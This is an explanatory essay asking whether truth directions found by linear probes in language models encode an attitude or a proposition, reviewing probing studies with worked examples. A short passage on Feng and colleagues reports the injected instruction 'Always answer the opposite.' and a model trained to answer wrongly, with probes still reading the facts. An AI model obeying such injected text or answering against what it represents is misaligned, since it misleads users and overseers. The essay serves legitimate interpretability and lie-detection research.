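# Does a truth direction in a language model encode an attitude or a proposition?

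## What is a truth direction, and what are an attitude and a proposition?

A language model is a program that continues text. While it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers. A truth direction is a direction in the space of these numbers along which true statements separate from false ones. A simple classifier applied to the numbers can often distinguish true sentences from false ones, even on a topic not used to fit it. Researchers reported the first such results in 2022 and 2023, and described them as a way to find out what a model believes, as distinct from what it writes.

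Philosophers divide a belief into an attitude, which is the stance a person takes, and a proposition, which is the claim the stance is about. When someone believes that Paris is in France, the attitude is believing and the proposition is that Paris is in France. A truth direction might encode either of these, or something else that correlates with them in the statements researchers have tested. The difference matters in practice because people now use truth directions to build lie detectors.

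### From a sentence to a vector

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. In either model, a sentence of eight tokens yields 256 activations to choose from.

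Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, ran each one through a model and recorded activations from several layers. They then trained a probe, a classifier that predicts a label from activations, on five of the topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. When they asked one of the models directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was about 54%, little better than chance. They interpreted the probe as extracting the model's "internal belief". A truth direction comes from a linear probe, which scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries; the vector of weights is the direction. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it did not yield a direction.

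In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes, after others had found that earlier probes failed on sentences containing "not". They worked with Meta's LLaMA-2 models and mostly with sentences built on a template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." To decide which activation to read, they gave the model a prompt ending in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and recorded how far each swap moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One influential group of activations was over the statement's last word and the full stop after it, where the model has already processed the whole statement. They chose the activation over the full stop, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model, because activations over the last word sometimes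 reflected the word itself, so that sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

### Three ways to find the direction

The most direct method takes averages. Let μ⁺ be the mean activation of the true statements in a dataset and μ⁻ the mean activation of the false ones. The truth direction is then

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

and a statement with activation x gets the truth score θ · x, the sum of the products of matching entries. (A projection in the strict sense also divides by the length of θ, which changes no ranking.)

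Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The activations in this table are invented.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 4) | 10 | 3 |
| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (1, 3) | 5 | 1 |
| Tokyo is in France (false) | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |

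The true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 1), so θ = (2, 1). "Paris is in France" scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. A threshold of 5.5, halfway between the average true score of 8 and the average false score of 3, sorts all four statements correctly. But "Tokyo is in Japan" scores only one point higher than "Paris is in Japan", because the second entry also affects the score and is much higher for Paris than for Tokyo.

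Logistic regression is the standard way to fit a linear probe. It fits a direction θ and an offset b so that σ(θ · x + b) is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a straight line can separate the two classes perfectly, it converges to the direction that leaves the widest gap between them. In the table, that direction is (1, 0), which ignores the second entry and leaves a gap of 2. The gap for (2, 1) is about 0.45 when it is scaled to the same length as (1, 0).

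As a classifier, (1, 0) is better here. But for both Paris and Tokyo, going from the false sentence to the true one adds exactly (2, 1) to the activation. The difference of means recovered that shift, and logistic regression did not. Marks and Tegmark raise this objection to logistic regression. They found that the difference of means classified real data about as accurately and picked out directions with more influence on the model's output. When the new statements resemble the training data, they also use the covariance of the activations to tilt the classification boundary, which corrects for the kind of interference in the Paris and Tokyo example.

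Both methods need someone to label the statements. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using a logical property of truth: a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be. They took yes-no questions and wrote out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". From every "Yes" activation they subtracted the average "Yes" activation, and they did the same for "No", since otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the answer word. A linear probe then gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training adjusts its direction to make the following sum small:

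(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises pairs whose probabilities do not add up to 1. The second penalises pairs that do not clearly favour one version. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01. Two probabilities of 0.5 also add up to 1, but they give a loss of 0.25. Rating both versions as likely, at 0.9 and 0.8, gives a loss of 1.13.

Swapping the first pair to 0.1 and 0.9 also gives a loss of 0.01, so the method finds an axis but doesn't determine which end is "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, and they sketch a way to choose without labels. A broader concern is that the formula requires only opposition within a pair, and other features of a text could also meet that requirement.

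The probe still worked fairly well, with an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. A smaller experiment encouraged talk of models having beliefs. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, which had little effect on most of the models. But for one, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Since the direction still separated right answers from wrong ones, it was natural to say that the model knew more than its answers showed.

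When statements are labeled, the labels record whether they are true of the world, which a model may represent incorrectly. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) follows the usual practice of defining truth operationally, as a label on simple, unambiguous statements. Marks and Tegmark used only statements that their models very probably understood. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that "true" and "true as far as the model can tell" apply to nearly the same sentences, so a probe fitted to such data gives little help in distinguishing the two properties.

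The idea comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023. Later work has qualified it considerably, but the methods are still in use. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, use the difference of means because more finely tuned probes transferred less well between answer formats. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe and reports that logistic regression and another linear classifier were the most accurate, the difference of means was reasonably accurate, and a small neural network did worse. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model.

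Recent results have weakened the expectation that a direction fitted on one kind of statement will work on all the others. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In tests on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five types of truth transferred to the other four. A probe trained on one special kind of lying scored about 0.28 on the same data, so it mostly ranked true statements below false ones. Training on all the data together did produce a direction that worked on every type. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that instructing the model to assess truth changes the direction found and how far it transfers, but that on harder tasks transfer fails whatever the instruction.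 *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) repeats an old caution about probing in general, that a probe can be accurate without tracking the property it is named after.

### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. For example, "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). An attitude is the stance someone takes towards a proposition. The encyclopedia gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition. Each of the three can vary while the others stay fixed.

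Three people can have the same proposition in mind, such as that the bridge is closed, and act differently. A driver who believes it takes another route. A driver who only supposes it while planning the trip works out how long the detour would take, then still heads for the bridge. A resident who is tired of the traffic may want the bridge to be closed, and writes to the council. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that philosophers often distinguish belief from desire by what should change when mind and world disagree. If the bridge is open, the believer is mistaken and should change her mind, while the resident has made no mistake and would like the world to change.

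The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this a mechanical form that suits computers. On his account, someone believes that the bridge is closed when they have an internal representation that means *the bridge is closed* and it plays the role of a belief in their thinking. If the same representation plays the role of a desire, it is a desire. The representation's meaning determines the proposition, and its role determines the attitude. Fodor's account does not settle whether a system also carries an explicit mark of the role that an outsider could easily read. Dispositionalists reject this account. They hold that a belief is a pattern in what someone is inclined to do, say and feel, and that the internal machinery is incidental. They could still treat a truth score as evidence of belief, but hardly as the belief itself.

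Beliefs can also be active or stored. Most people believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep, but they actively judge it to be so only when the subject comes up. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks, locating stored attitudes in the weights, the numbers fixed by training, and active ones in the activations. A truth score is computed from activations, so it measures at most an active judgement that the model makes while it processes the statement. Any conclusion about the model's stored beliefs requires a further inference.

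Chalmers's paper explains most clearly why attitudes and propositions need separate treatment. Interpretability, the effort to explain an AI system in terms people can follow, has been good at finding concepts inside models, but he argues that it also needs to find propositions. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. He adds that "we need attitudes, not just propositions," because a system that represents a war breaking out may believe that one has broken out, or may have it as a goal. Some object that a language model has no mind and so no beliefs. He replies that one can work with a thinner notion of attitudes, on which even a thermostat represents the present temperature and has a goal for it. The belief-like attitude in this thin sense can be called acceptance, which means taking a proposition to be true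 and relying on it.

Chalmers also considers whether the features that sparse auto-encoders find in models correspond to concepts, propositions or attitudes. A sparse auto-encoder is an auxiliary network that re-describes an activation as a short list of active features. In the study he describes, just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and many of those may be concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Rwanda and sadness. He suggests that some features may correspond to propositions, such as one that responds when a piece of code is unsafe, and that others may correspond to attitudes, as a feature for the model's own uncertainty would. But he says that published work does not show that attitudes such as goals are among the features. He also says that probes apply to belief-like attitudes and do not obviously extend to others. He does not discuss whether a truth direction encodes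 an attitude or a proposition.

### Four readings of one score

Suppose that a model processes the statement "Paris is in France" and that its activation gets a high truth score.

On the proposition reading, the direction represents what the model believes, that Paris is in France. On the attitude reading, that content is represented elsewhere in the activations, and the high score indicates that the model accepts it. The score would indicate acceptance of any other active content in the same way. On the truth-property reading, the score represents the statement "Paris is in France" as being true. This is another content, about the statement, rather than acceptance of it. On the familiarity reading, the score is high because "Paris is in France" is a likely, common or well-known thing to write.

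Classing a statement as true is different from accepting it, but people normally do both, so the attitude reading and the truth-property reading are easy to confuse. A clerk with an answer key could correctly stamp each card in a stack "true" or "false" even if he couldn't read the language on the cards. If one card said that Paris is in France, he would class that sentence as true without accepting that Paris is in France, because he wouldn't know the card was about Paris.

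*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) holds that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance, a view close to the familiarity reading. It gauges how unusual a statement has become mainly by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is for a model.

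## Can a single direction hold the proposition believed?

On the proposition reading, a truth direction carries what the model believes. The simplest objection is that "Paris is in France" and "2 + 2 = 4" say different things, yet a good truth direction gives both of them a high score. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. The belief that Paris is in France and the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 share an attitude and differ in their propositions. Whatever carries the proposition must differ between the two.
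2. A truth direction is one fixed vector. It is the same vector whichever sentence the model is processing, so the vector cannot account for the difference.
3. The truth score does vary from sentence to sentence. But if the direction works well, both of these sentences score high, and nothing requires their scores to differ.
4. So neither the direction nor the score settles which proposition is at issue. That has to come from the rest of the activation, from activations over other tokens, or from the text the researcher typed in.

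When a researcher reports that a model believes Paris is in France, the probe gives her only a high score, and she supplies the sentence herself. She could not tell from the score alone what the model believes.

The invented activations in the earlier table show the same thing. Along (1, 0), "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" both scored 3, and so would any other activation whose first entry is 3. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, fixing the score leaves 4,095 dimensions free. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) makes the general point that a projection measures how much of a chosen direction is present, and that one cannot work back from that number to the features that produced it.

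Real scores are rarely identical. In the table, the same two sentences scored 10 and 6 along (2, 1), and that gap came from interference by the second entry. A single number with enough decimal places could in principle encode any proposition, but none of the usual methods for finding a truth direction is designed to produce such a code. A reader would need a list of which score stands for which proposition, and "Snow is white" would have to get the same score as "Schnee ist weiss" and a different score from every other truth.

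The argument leaves open that the activation as a whole carries the proposition. Any activation x splits into a part along the truth direction θ and a remainder r at right angles to it:

x = ((θ · x) / (θ · θ)) θ + r

The remainder of the activation could encode that the sentence is about Paris and France, and the part along θ could then be one component of a larger representation of the belief. Marks and Tegmark observed that sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false, which suggests that activations hold content of this kind. On this picture, the direction is what true statements have in common, which fits the attitude reading and the truth-property reading equally well.

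The argument also applies only to a direction used for many propositions. A direction that responded to a single proposition could encode it, and some researchers have built probes that come close to this.

### Probes for particular propositions

Researchers usually test a truth probe by changing the statement, but they can also keep the proposition fixed and change the situation. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) does this with two older models, BART and T5, and two miniature worlds. In Alchemy, a text lists the coloured liquid in each of several beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix. In TextWorld, a player moves through rooms, opening chests and picking up keys. If a chest holds only a key and the player takes it, "the chest is empty" goes from false to true, although the text never states this.

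Their probe has two inputs. One is h, the average activation over the words that name the object, such as the opening description of the first beaker. The other is e(φ), the model's own encoding of a proposition φ, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". For Alchemy, the probe multiplies h by a learned matrix W, compares the result with each candidate proposition, and labels the best match as true. The score of a proposition is

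e(φ) · (W h) = (Wᵀ e(φ)) · h

The right-hand side multiplies the activation by the vector Wᵀ e(φ). This vector changes with the proposition, so in effect each proposition has its own direction, whereas a truth direction is the same θ for every proposition.

With T5, the probe got every proposition about an object right for 75.5% of Alchemy beakers and 96.9% of TextWorld objects and pairs of objects. These figures should be compared with baselines, because most things in such a world stay as they were. A network with random weights reached 64.9% for beakers and 74.5% in TextWorld, where always guessing an object's most common state reached 81.8%. The probe recovered the entire state less often, in 14.3% of Alchemy cases and 53.8% of TextWorld cases.

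Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. They took one text in which the first beaker is emptied and another in which the second is emptied, and copied the second beaker's activations from the second text into the first. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but 75.4% of the instructions T5 then generated made sense with both empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. This is fairly good evidence that the activations carry specific facts about specific objects, at least in worlds this simple.

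It is less clear where a model keeps such facts. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 70B on texts about the contents of seven boxes and did not consistently find the overall state of the boxes in the activation at the final token. Truth probes often read a single activation near the end of a sentence, so a proposition could be missing from that activation but recoverable from several positions together.

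### Assembling a proposition from several activations

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) counts the work on Alchemy and TextWorld, and a similar study of the board game Othello by Kenneth Li and colleagues, as earlier probing for propositional beliefs. In Othello, a proposition might be that a certain square holds a black disc. In all these studies, the researchers choose in advance which propositions to probe for. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt wanted to read propositions out of a model without listing them first, by finding their parts and combining them.

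They used a 13-billion-parameter model and passages about two people, each with a country, a favourite food and an occupation. One example is "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." A name probe first checks the activation over each token. It has one vector for each name it can detect, made by subtracting the average activation for all names from the average for that name. It outputs the name whose vector best matches the token's activation, or nothing if no match is strong enough. Here it picks out "Greg" and "Laura". An occupation probe built the same way picks out "nurse" and "physicist".

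These probes find four words and no propositions, since the same words also occur in "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse." To decide who does which job, Feng and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that activations contain a binding component as well as a component for the word's meaning:

activation over "Greg" = (vector for Greg) + (binding vector for the first pair)

The activations over "Greg" and "nurse" have matching binding vectors, and those over "Laura" and "physicist" have a different matching pair. All of the binding vectors lie in a small subspace. If, for illustration, "Greg" is at (1, 0) in that subspace, "Laura" at (0, 1) and "nurse" at (0.9, 0.2), then "nurse" has a similarity of 0.9 to "Greg" and 0.2 to "Laura", so the procedure assigns the job to Greg. Because "nurse" is an occupation, the predicate must be WorksAs, and the output is WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

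To find the subspace, the researchers moved the binding vectors of the two pairs to their midpoints, so that the model gave the right answer about who lived where a probability of about 0.5. They then looked for pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to a country, that raised this probability again. When they swapped only the 50 most important of the 5,120 dimensions between two names, the model also swapped the countries in its answers. Swapping random subspaces could not do this without changing the names as well.

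The table compares the probes with asking the model about the passage. "All correct" is the share of passages for which a method returned exactly the right six propositions. "Overlap" is the number of propositions in both the output and the right answer, divided by the number in either. An output with five right propositions and one wrong one scores 5/7, or 0.71.

| Passages | All correct: asking | All correct: probes | Overlap: asking | Overlap: probes |
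|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories after the same instruction | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction to answer the opposite is a prompt injection, a command hidden in text the model has been given to read. It made the model's answers much less accurate but barely affected the probes, even though it came before the passage and so could have changed the activations over "Greg" and "nurse". When a passage contradicted a gender stereotype, for instance by making a nurse male, both the model's answers and the probes became less accurate, though the probes' accuracy fell less. Feng and colleagues conclude that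 gender bias affects both how the model binds facts together and how it answers questions about them.

The method covers only a fixed set of names, countries, foods and jobs, and with three people in the passage, the similarity measure does not clearly separate the second from the third. But it shows that reading a proposition requires vectors for dozens of names and jobs, activations at two or more positions, and a measure of which ones belong together. Replacing the binding subspace with a random one reduced overlap on the templates from 0.99 to 0.33.

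Propositional probes return a proposition but no attitude, whereas a truth direction lacks the proposition. A passage that began "Suppose that Greg is a nurse" would contain the same name and job to bind as one that asserted it, and no step in the procedure distinguishes supposing from asserting.

### How general truth directions are

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes transferred between five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind, and the probe for definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. This transfer makes a truth direction less informative about a statement's subject matter than it might be if it worked for only one kind. Since the factual probes also work on fiction, a statement's high score on one of them does not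 show whether it is about the real world or a fictional one.

Oddly, most of these probes point in nearly perpendicular directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* explains this by how activations are spread out. They have 8,192 entries in the 70-billion-parameter model but vary mostly along fewer than 100 dimensions, and a disagreement between two probes about the remaining dimensions hardly affects their scores. A better measure of similarity weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

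similarity of a and b = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose the first entry has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they look almost opposite, but the weighted measure puts them at 0.995. Across all pairs of datasets, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, and the ordinary cosine for 56%. A large angle between two truth directions is poor evidence that they represent different things.

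A direction that transfers well may not be the only one, so the researchers used erasure experiments to look for others. They fitted a probe to all the data together, removed its direction, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated. To remove a direction v of length 1 from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along v: x′ = x − (v · x)v. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of statements correctly, depending on the dataset, and the next few, all at right angles to it, also worked on all the datasets. So there are several general truth directions. After removing these and others shared by groups of datasets, the researchers fitted probes to each dataset alone. Most of these directions were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on the rest.

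A second experiment erased all the linear information about one kind of truth and refitted the probes. Accuracy on the erased kind dropped to chance. The other probes still worked on their own data, but they now transferred to some kinds and failed on others, which suggests that a few kinds of truth share directions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements, so a direction specific to one dataset may partly reflect how that dataset's false statements were worded. The paper acknowledges that the generated data may contain spurious features.

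The steering comparison used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 1,024 factual questions, each paired with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The researchers added a scaled direction to the model's activations at layer 15 and measured how much this changed the difference log P(correct) − log P(wrong). Domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction made both answers more likely but lowered the difference by 0.07, because the wrong answer's log probability rose more.

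These effects are small, and the questions favour directions fitted to facts. The general direction was also fitted to data in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion, and the direction specific to that data did even worse. The results still bear on content, because one of the directions that helped was fitted to statements about chemical elements, though the test questions were not limited to chemistry. If that direction carried propositions about elements, it is hard to see why it would help with questions on other subjects.

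### One axis and what a model knows

Vicidomini asks how much of the truth signal lies along one axis in fourteen models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The data are pairs of statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini subtracts one activation from the other in each pair and uses the direction along which these differences are largest overall as the axis, then compares it with a logistic regression probe on the full activation.

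In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the axis scored 0.938 and the full probe 0.989 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, a gap of 0.051. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection with many obscure facts, the scores were 0.792 and 0.854, a gap of 0.062. When prompted, the model could produce only 32% of a sample of these facts. On a mixture of CounterFact and another dataset, the scores were 0.638 and 0.841, a gap of 0.203. Vicidomini concludes that representing truth takes more dimensions when the model has learned fewer of the facts and when the material is more varied. Vicidomini also reports that, within a family of models, the gap is smaller in models that have learned more.

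| Model | Facts produced | One axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite 3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |
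| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |

These figures don't support the claim about families well. The gap shrinks with knowledge for Llama, but it grows slightly for Granite and between the two smallest Qwen models, and a great deal for Gemma. The difference between 0.051 and 0.062 is also smaller than the sampling error of one such score, which Vicidomini puts at about 0.022 for 250 pairs. The figures better support the simpler claim that, except in Gemma, the axis itself separates true from false more cleanly in models that can produce more of the facts.

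The comparison also has a conceptual problem, because a logistic regression probe uses a single direction too. The gap therefore compares two ways of choosing a direction, like (2, 1) and (1, 0) in the earlier table, and doesn't measure how many dimensions truth occupies. The 0.203 does suggest that in mixed material, the most prominent difference between true and false sentences is a poor guide to the best way of separating them.

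These results also depend on which token is read. Vicidomini, like Marks and Tegmark, reads the activation at a final full stop. Without the full stop, the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016, because the axis partly reflected which word had been used. Content can therefore leak into a truth direction, but here the leak was a flaw in the measurement.

### The cost of being general

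The more general a truth direction is, the more similarly it responds to true statements on different subjects, and the less it distinguishes between them. The definitional, empirical, logical and fictional datasets in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* contain about 4,800 statements, half of them true. If a statement picked at random from these datasets scores high on a perfect general direction, it could be any of the roughly 2,400 true ones. The score provides one bit of information, but identifying the statement takes about twelve.

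A domain-specific direction does no better at identifying the statement. If a direction is perfect on definitions and at chance on everything else, a high score is compatible with the 600 true definitions and about half of the other 3,600 statements, which again leaves 2,400 candidates. Knowing that the statement is a definition would reduce these to 600, but that knowledge does not come from the direction.

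Narrowing the domain further helps only up to a point. Vicidomini fitted separate axes for 33 relations, including mother tongue, citizenship and manufacturer. A perfect axis for mother tongues would give a high score to every correct pairing of a person with a language, so the score alone would not show which person or language was involved. A direction could identify a proposition only if it gave that proposition a high score and other truths low scores, but then it would no longer separate true statements from false ones in general.

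## Which part of a sentence does the direction evaluate?

A truth direction that doesn't encode a proposition might still mark one as true or accepted, and that mark must apply to some content. "Paris is in France" has only one candidate. "Paris is not in France" has two: the whole sentence, which is false, and the clause inside the negation, "Paris is in France", which is true. The direction should give the sentence a low score if it evaluates the whole sentence and a high score if it evaluates the clause.

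### Early probes and the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probe on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got similar accuracy on affirmative sentences. They then negated the test sentences, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

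| Test topic | Layer (of 60) | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Scientific facts | 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Scientific facts | 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 52 | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |
| Companies | 56 | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Companies | 60 | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

For the last column, the training data also included the affirmative versions of the test sentences and negated sentences from the other topic. This data covered the relevant facts and many uses of "not", but the probes still did only a little better than guessing.

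Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. They list candidates such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Better data can rule out some of these, but researchers can only train probes on sentences they can label with confidence, and those tend to be commonly believed and easy to verify.

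The probe's 37% accuracy on negated sentences narrows the list. A probe for "true and contains no negation" would call every negated sentence false and be right half the time. Accuracy below half means that the probe tended to get negated sentences backwards, as it would if it responded to the clause inside the negation. The reversal was only partial, because if the probe had judged only that clause, as accurately as it judged affirmative facts, it would have scored about 18%.

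They also rebuilt the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, using pairs made of a sentence and its negation. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the method doesn't determine which end of the axis is "true". At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had mostly learned to detect "not", which subtracting the average for each type was supposed to prevent.

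Their deeper objection is that many properties besides truth meet the method's coherence requirement. For example, the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1.

### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation for the reversal. They took true and false sentences on six topics, added a version of each with "not", and recorded activations over the final token at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. They approximate each activation as

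activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic and sentence type, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for every sentence. Bürger and colleagues choose them to minimize the squared distance between the approximation and the real activations. They call t_G the general truth direction and t_P the polarity-sensitive one.

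Suppose, for illustration, that t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1.5).

| Statement | τ | p | τp | Activation minus μ | Score along (1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 |

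A researcher who has only the first two sentences subtracts the false activation from the true one and gets (2, 3), which points the same way as (1, 1.5). This direction is right about both affirmative sentences and wrong about both negated ones. When t_G and t_P are at right angles, the score of a negated sentence along t_G + t_P is

τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

so the direction reverses whenever t_P is the longer vector. If the two have equal length, negated sentences all score zero and the direction cannot sort them.

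On topics left out of the fitting, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated sentences, while t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative sentences and close to 0 for negated ones. An AUROC of 0 is as informative as an AUROC of 1, because anyone who knows which sentences contain "not" can flip their scores and sort the sentences correctly. But the flipped scores no longer measure the same thing as the originals. Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar point with a man who forecasts stock prices accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong, even though the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts.

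### The clause inside the negation

The name "polarity-sensitive" refers to how negation flips t_P's relation to the truth of the whole sentence, but its relation to the truth of the clause stays the same. The clause's truth value is τp, which equals τ in an affirmative sentence and −τ in a negated one. In the table, τp is +1 in exactly the two rows that mention France. t_P therefore behaves like an evaluation of whether Paris is in France, even when the sentence negates that claim, while t_G behaves like an evaluation of the whole sentence.

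Which part of a sentence the direction evaluates affects what counts as an error. A model could accept that Paris is in France while processing a sentence that denies it. On the attitude reading, a high score along t_P for "Paris is not in France" might correctly reflect that acceptance. The score looks like an error only if we assume the direction should evaluate the whole sentence.

However, t_P might respond to the association between "Paris" and "France", a cruder feature than the clause and a form of familiarity. Marks and Tegmark suggest that "close association" could separate true from false city sentences in opposite directions depending on whether they contain "not". Sentences about cities cannot show whether t_P responds to the clause or the association, because the true clauses are also the ones that pair associated names.

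Comparisons of numbers are more useful here because word association is little help in judging them. "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" is false, and swapping the two numbers makes it true without changing which words appear. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false comparisons separate along t_G but not along t_P. They infer that the model doesn't class every sentence as affirmative or negated. But a comparison without "not" is still a clause that is true or false, so if t_P evaluated clauses in general, it should have separated these too. Its failure to do so is some evidence for association, though it rests on two narrow datasets.

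Related sentences can also give opposite results without the word "not". Marks and Tegmark found that in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, true and false "larger than" sentences separate in the opposite direction from true and false "smaller than" sentences. A direction that tracked whether the first number is larger would produce this pattern, because "x is larger than y" is true and "x is smaller than y" is false when x is the larger number. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false sentences of both kinds separated along a common direction.

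### How the balance shifts between layers

Bürger and colleagues read only one layer per model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* examines every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. A probe fitted to affirmative city sentences was almost perfect on them from layer 4. On the negated versions, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, then rose to a high value in the middle layers. The shares of truth-related variance show a similar shift:

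| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

By layer 16, t_P is weakening and t_G explains more of the variance. This suggests that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth.

The paper's conclusion that early-layer probes mainly capture sentence polarity, a surface feature, understates what they detect. A probe that detected only the presence of "not" would score 0.5 on a set of negated sentences, since all of them contain it. To score close to 0, a probe must detect whether the city and country belong together. The early layers seem to represent this information without the effect of "not" on it.

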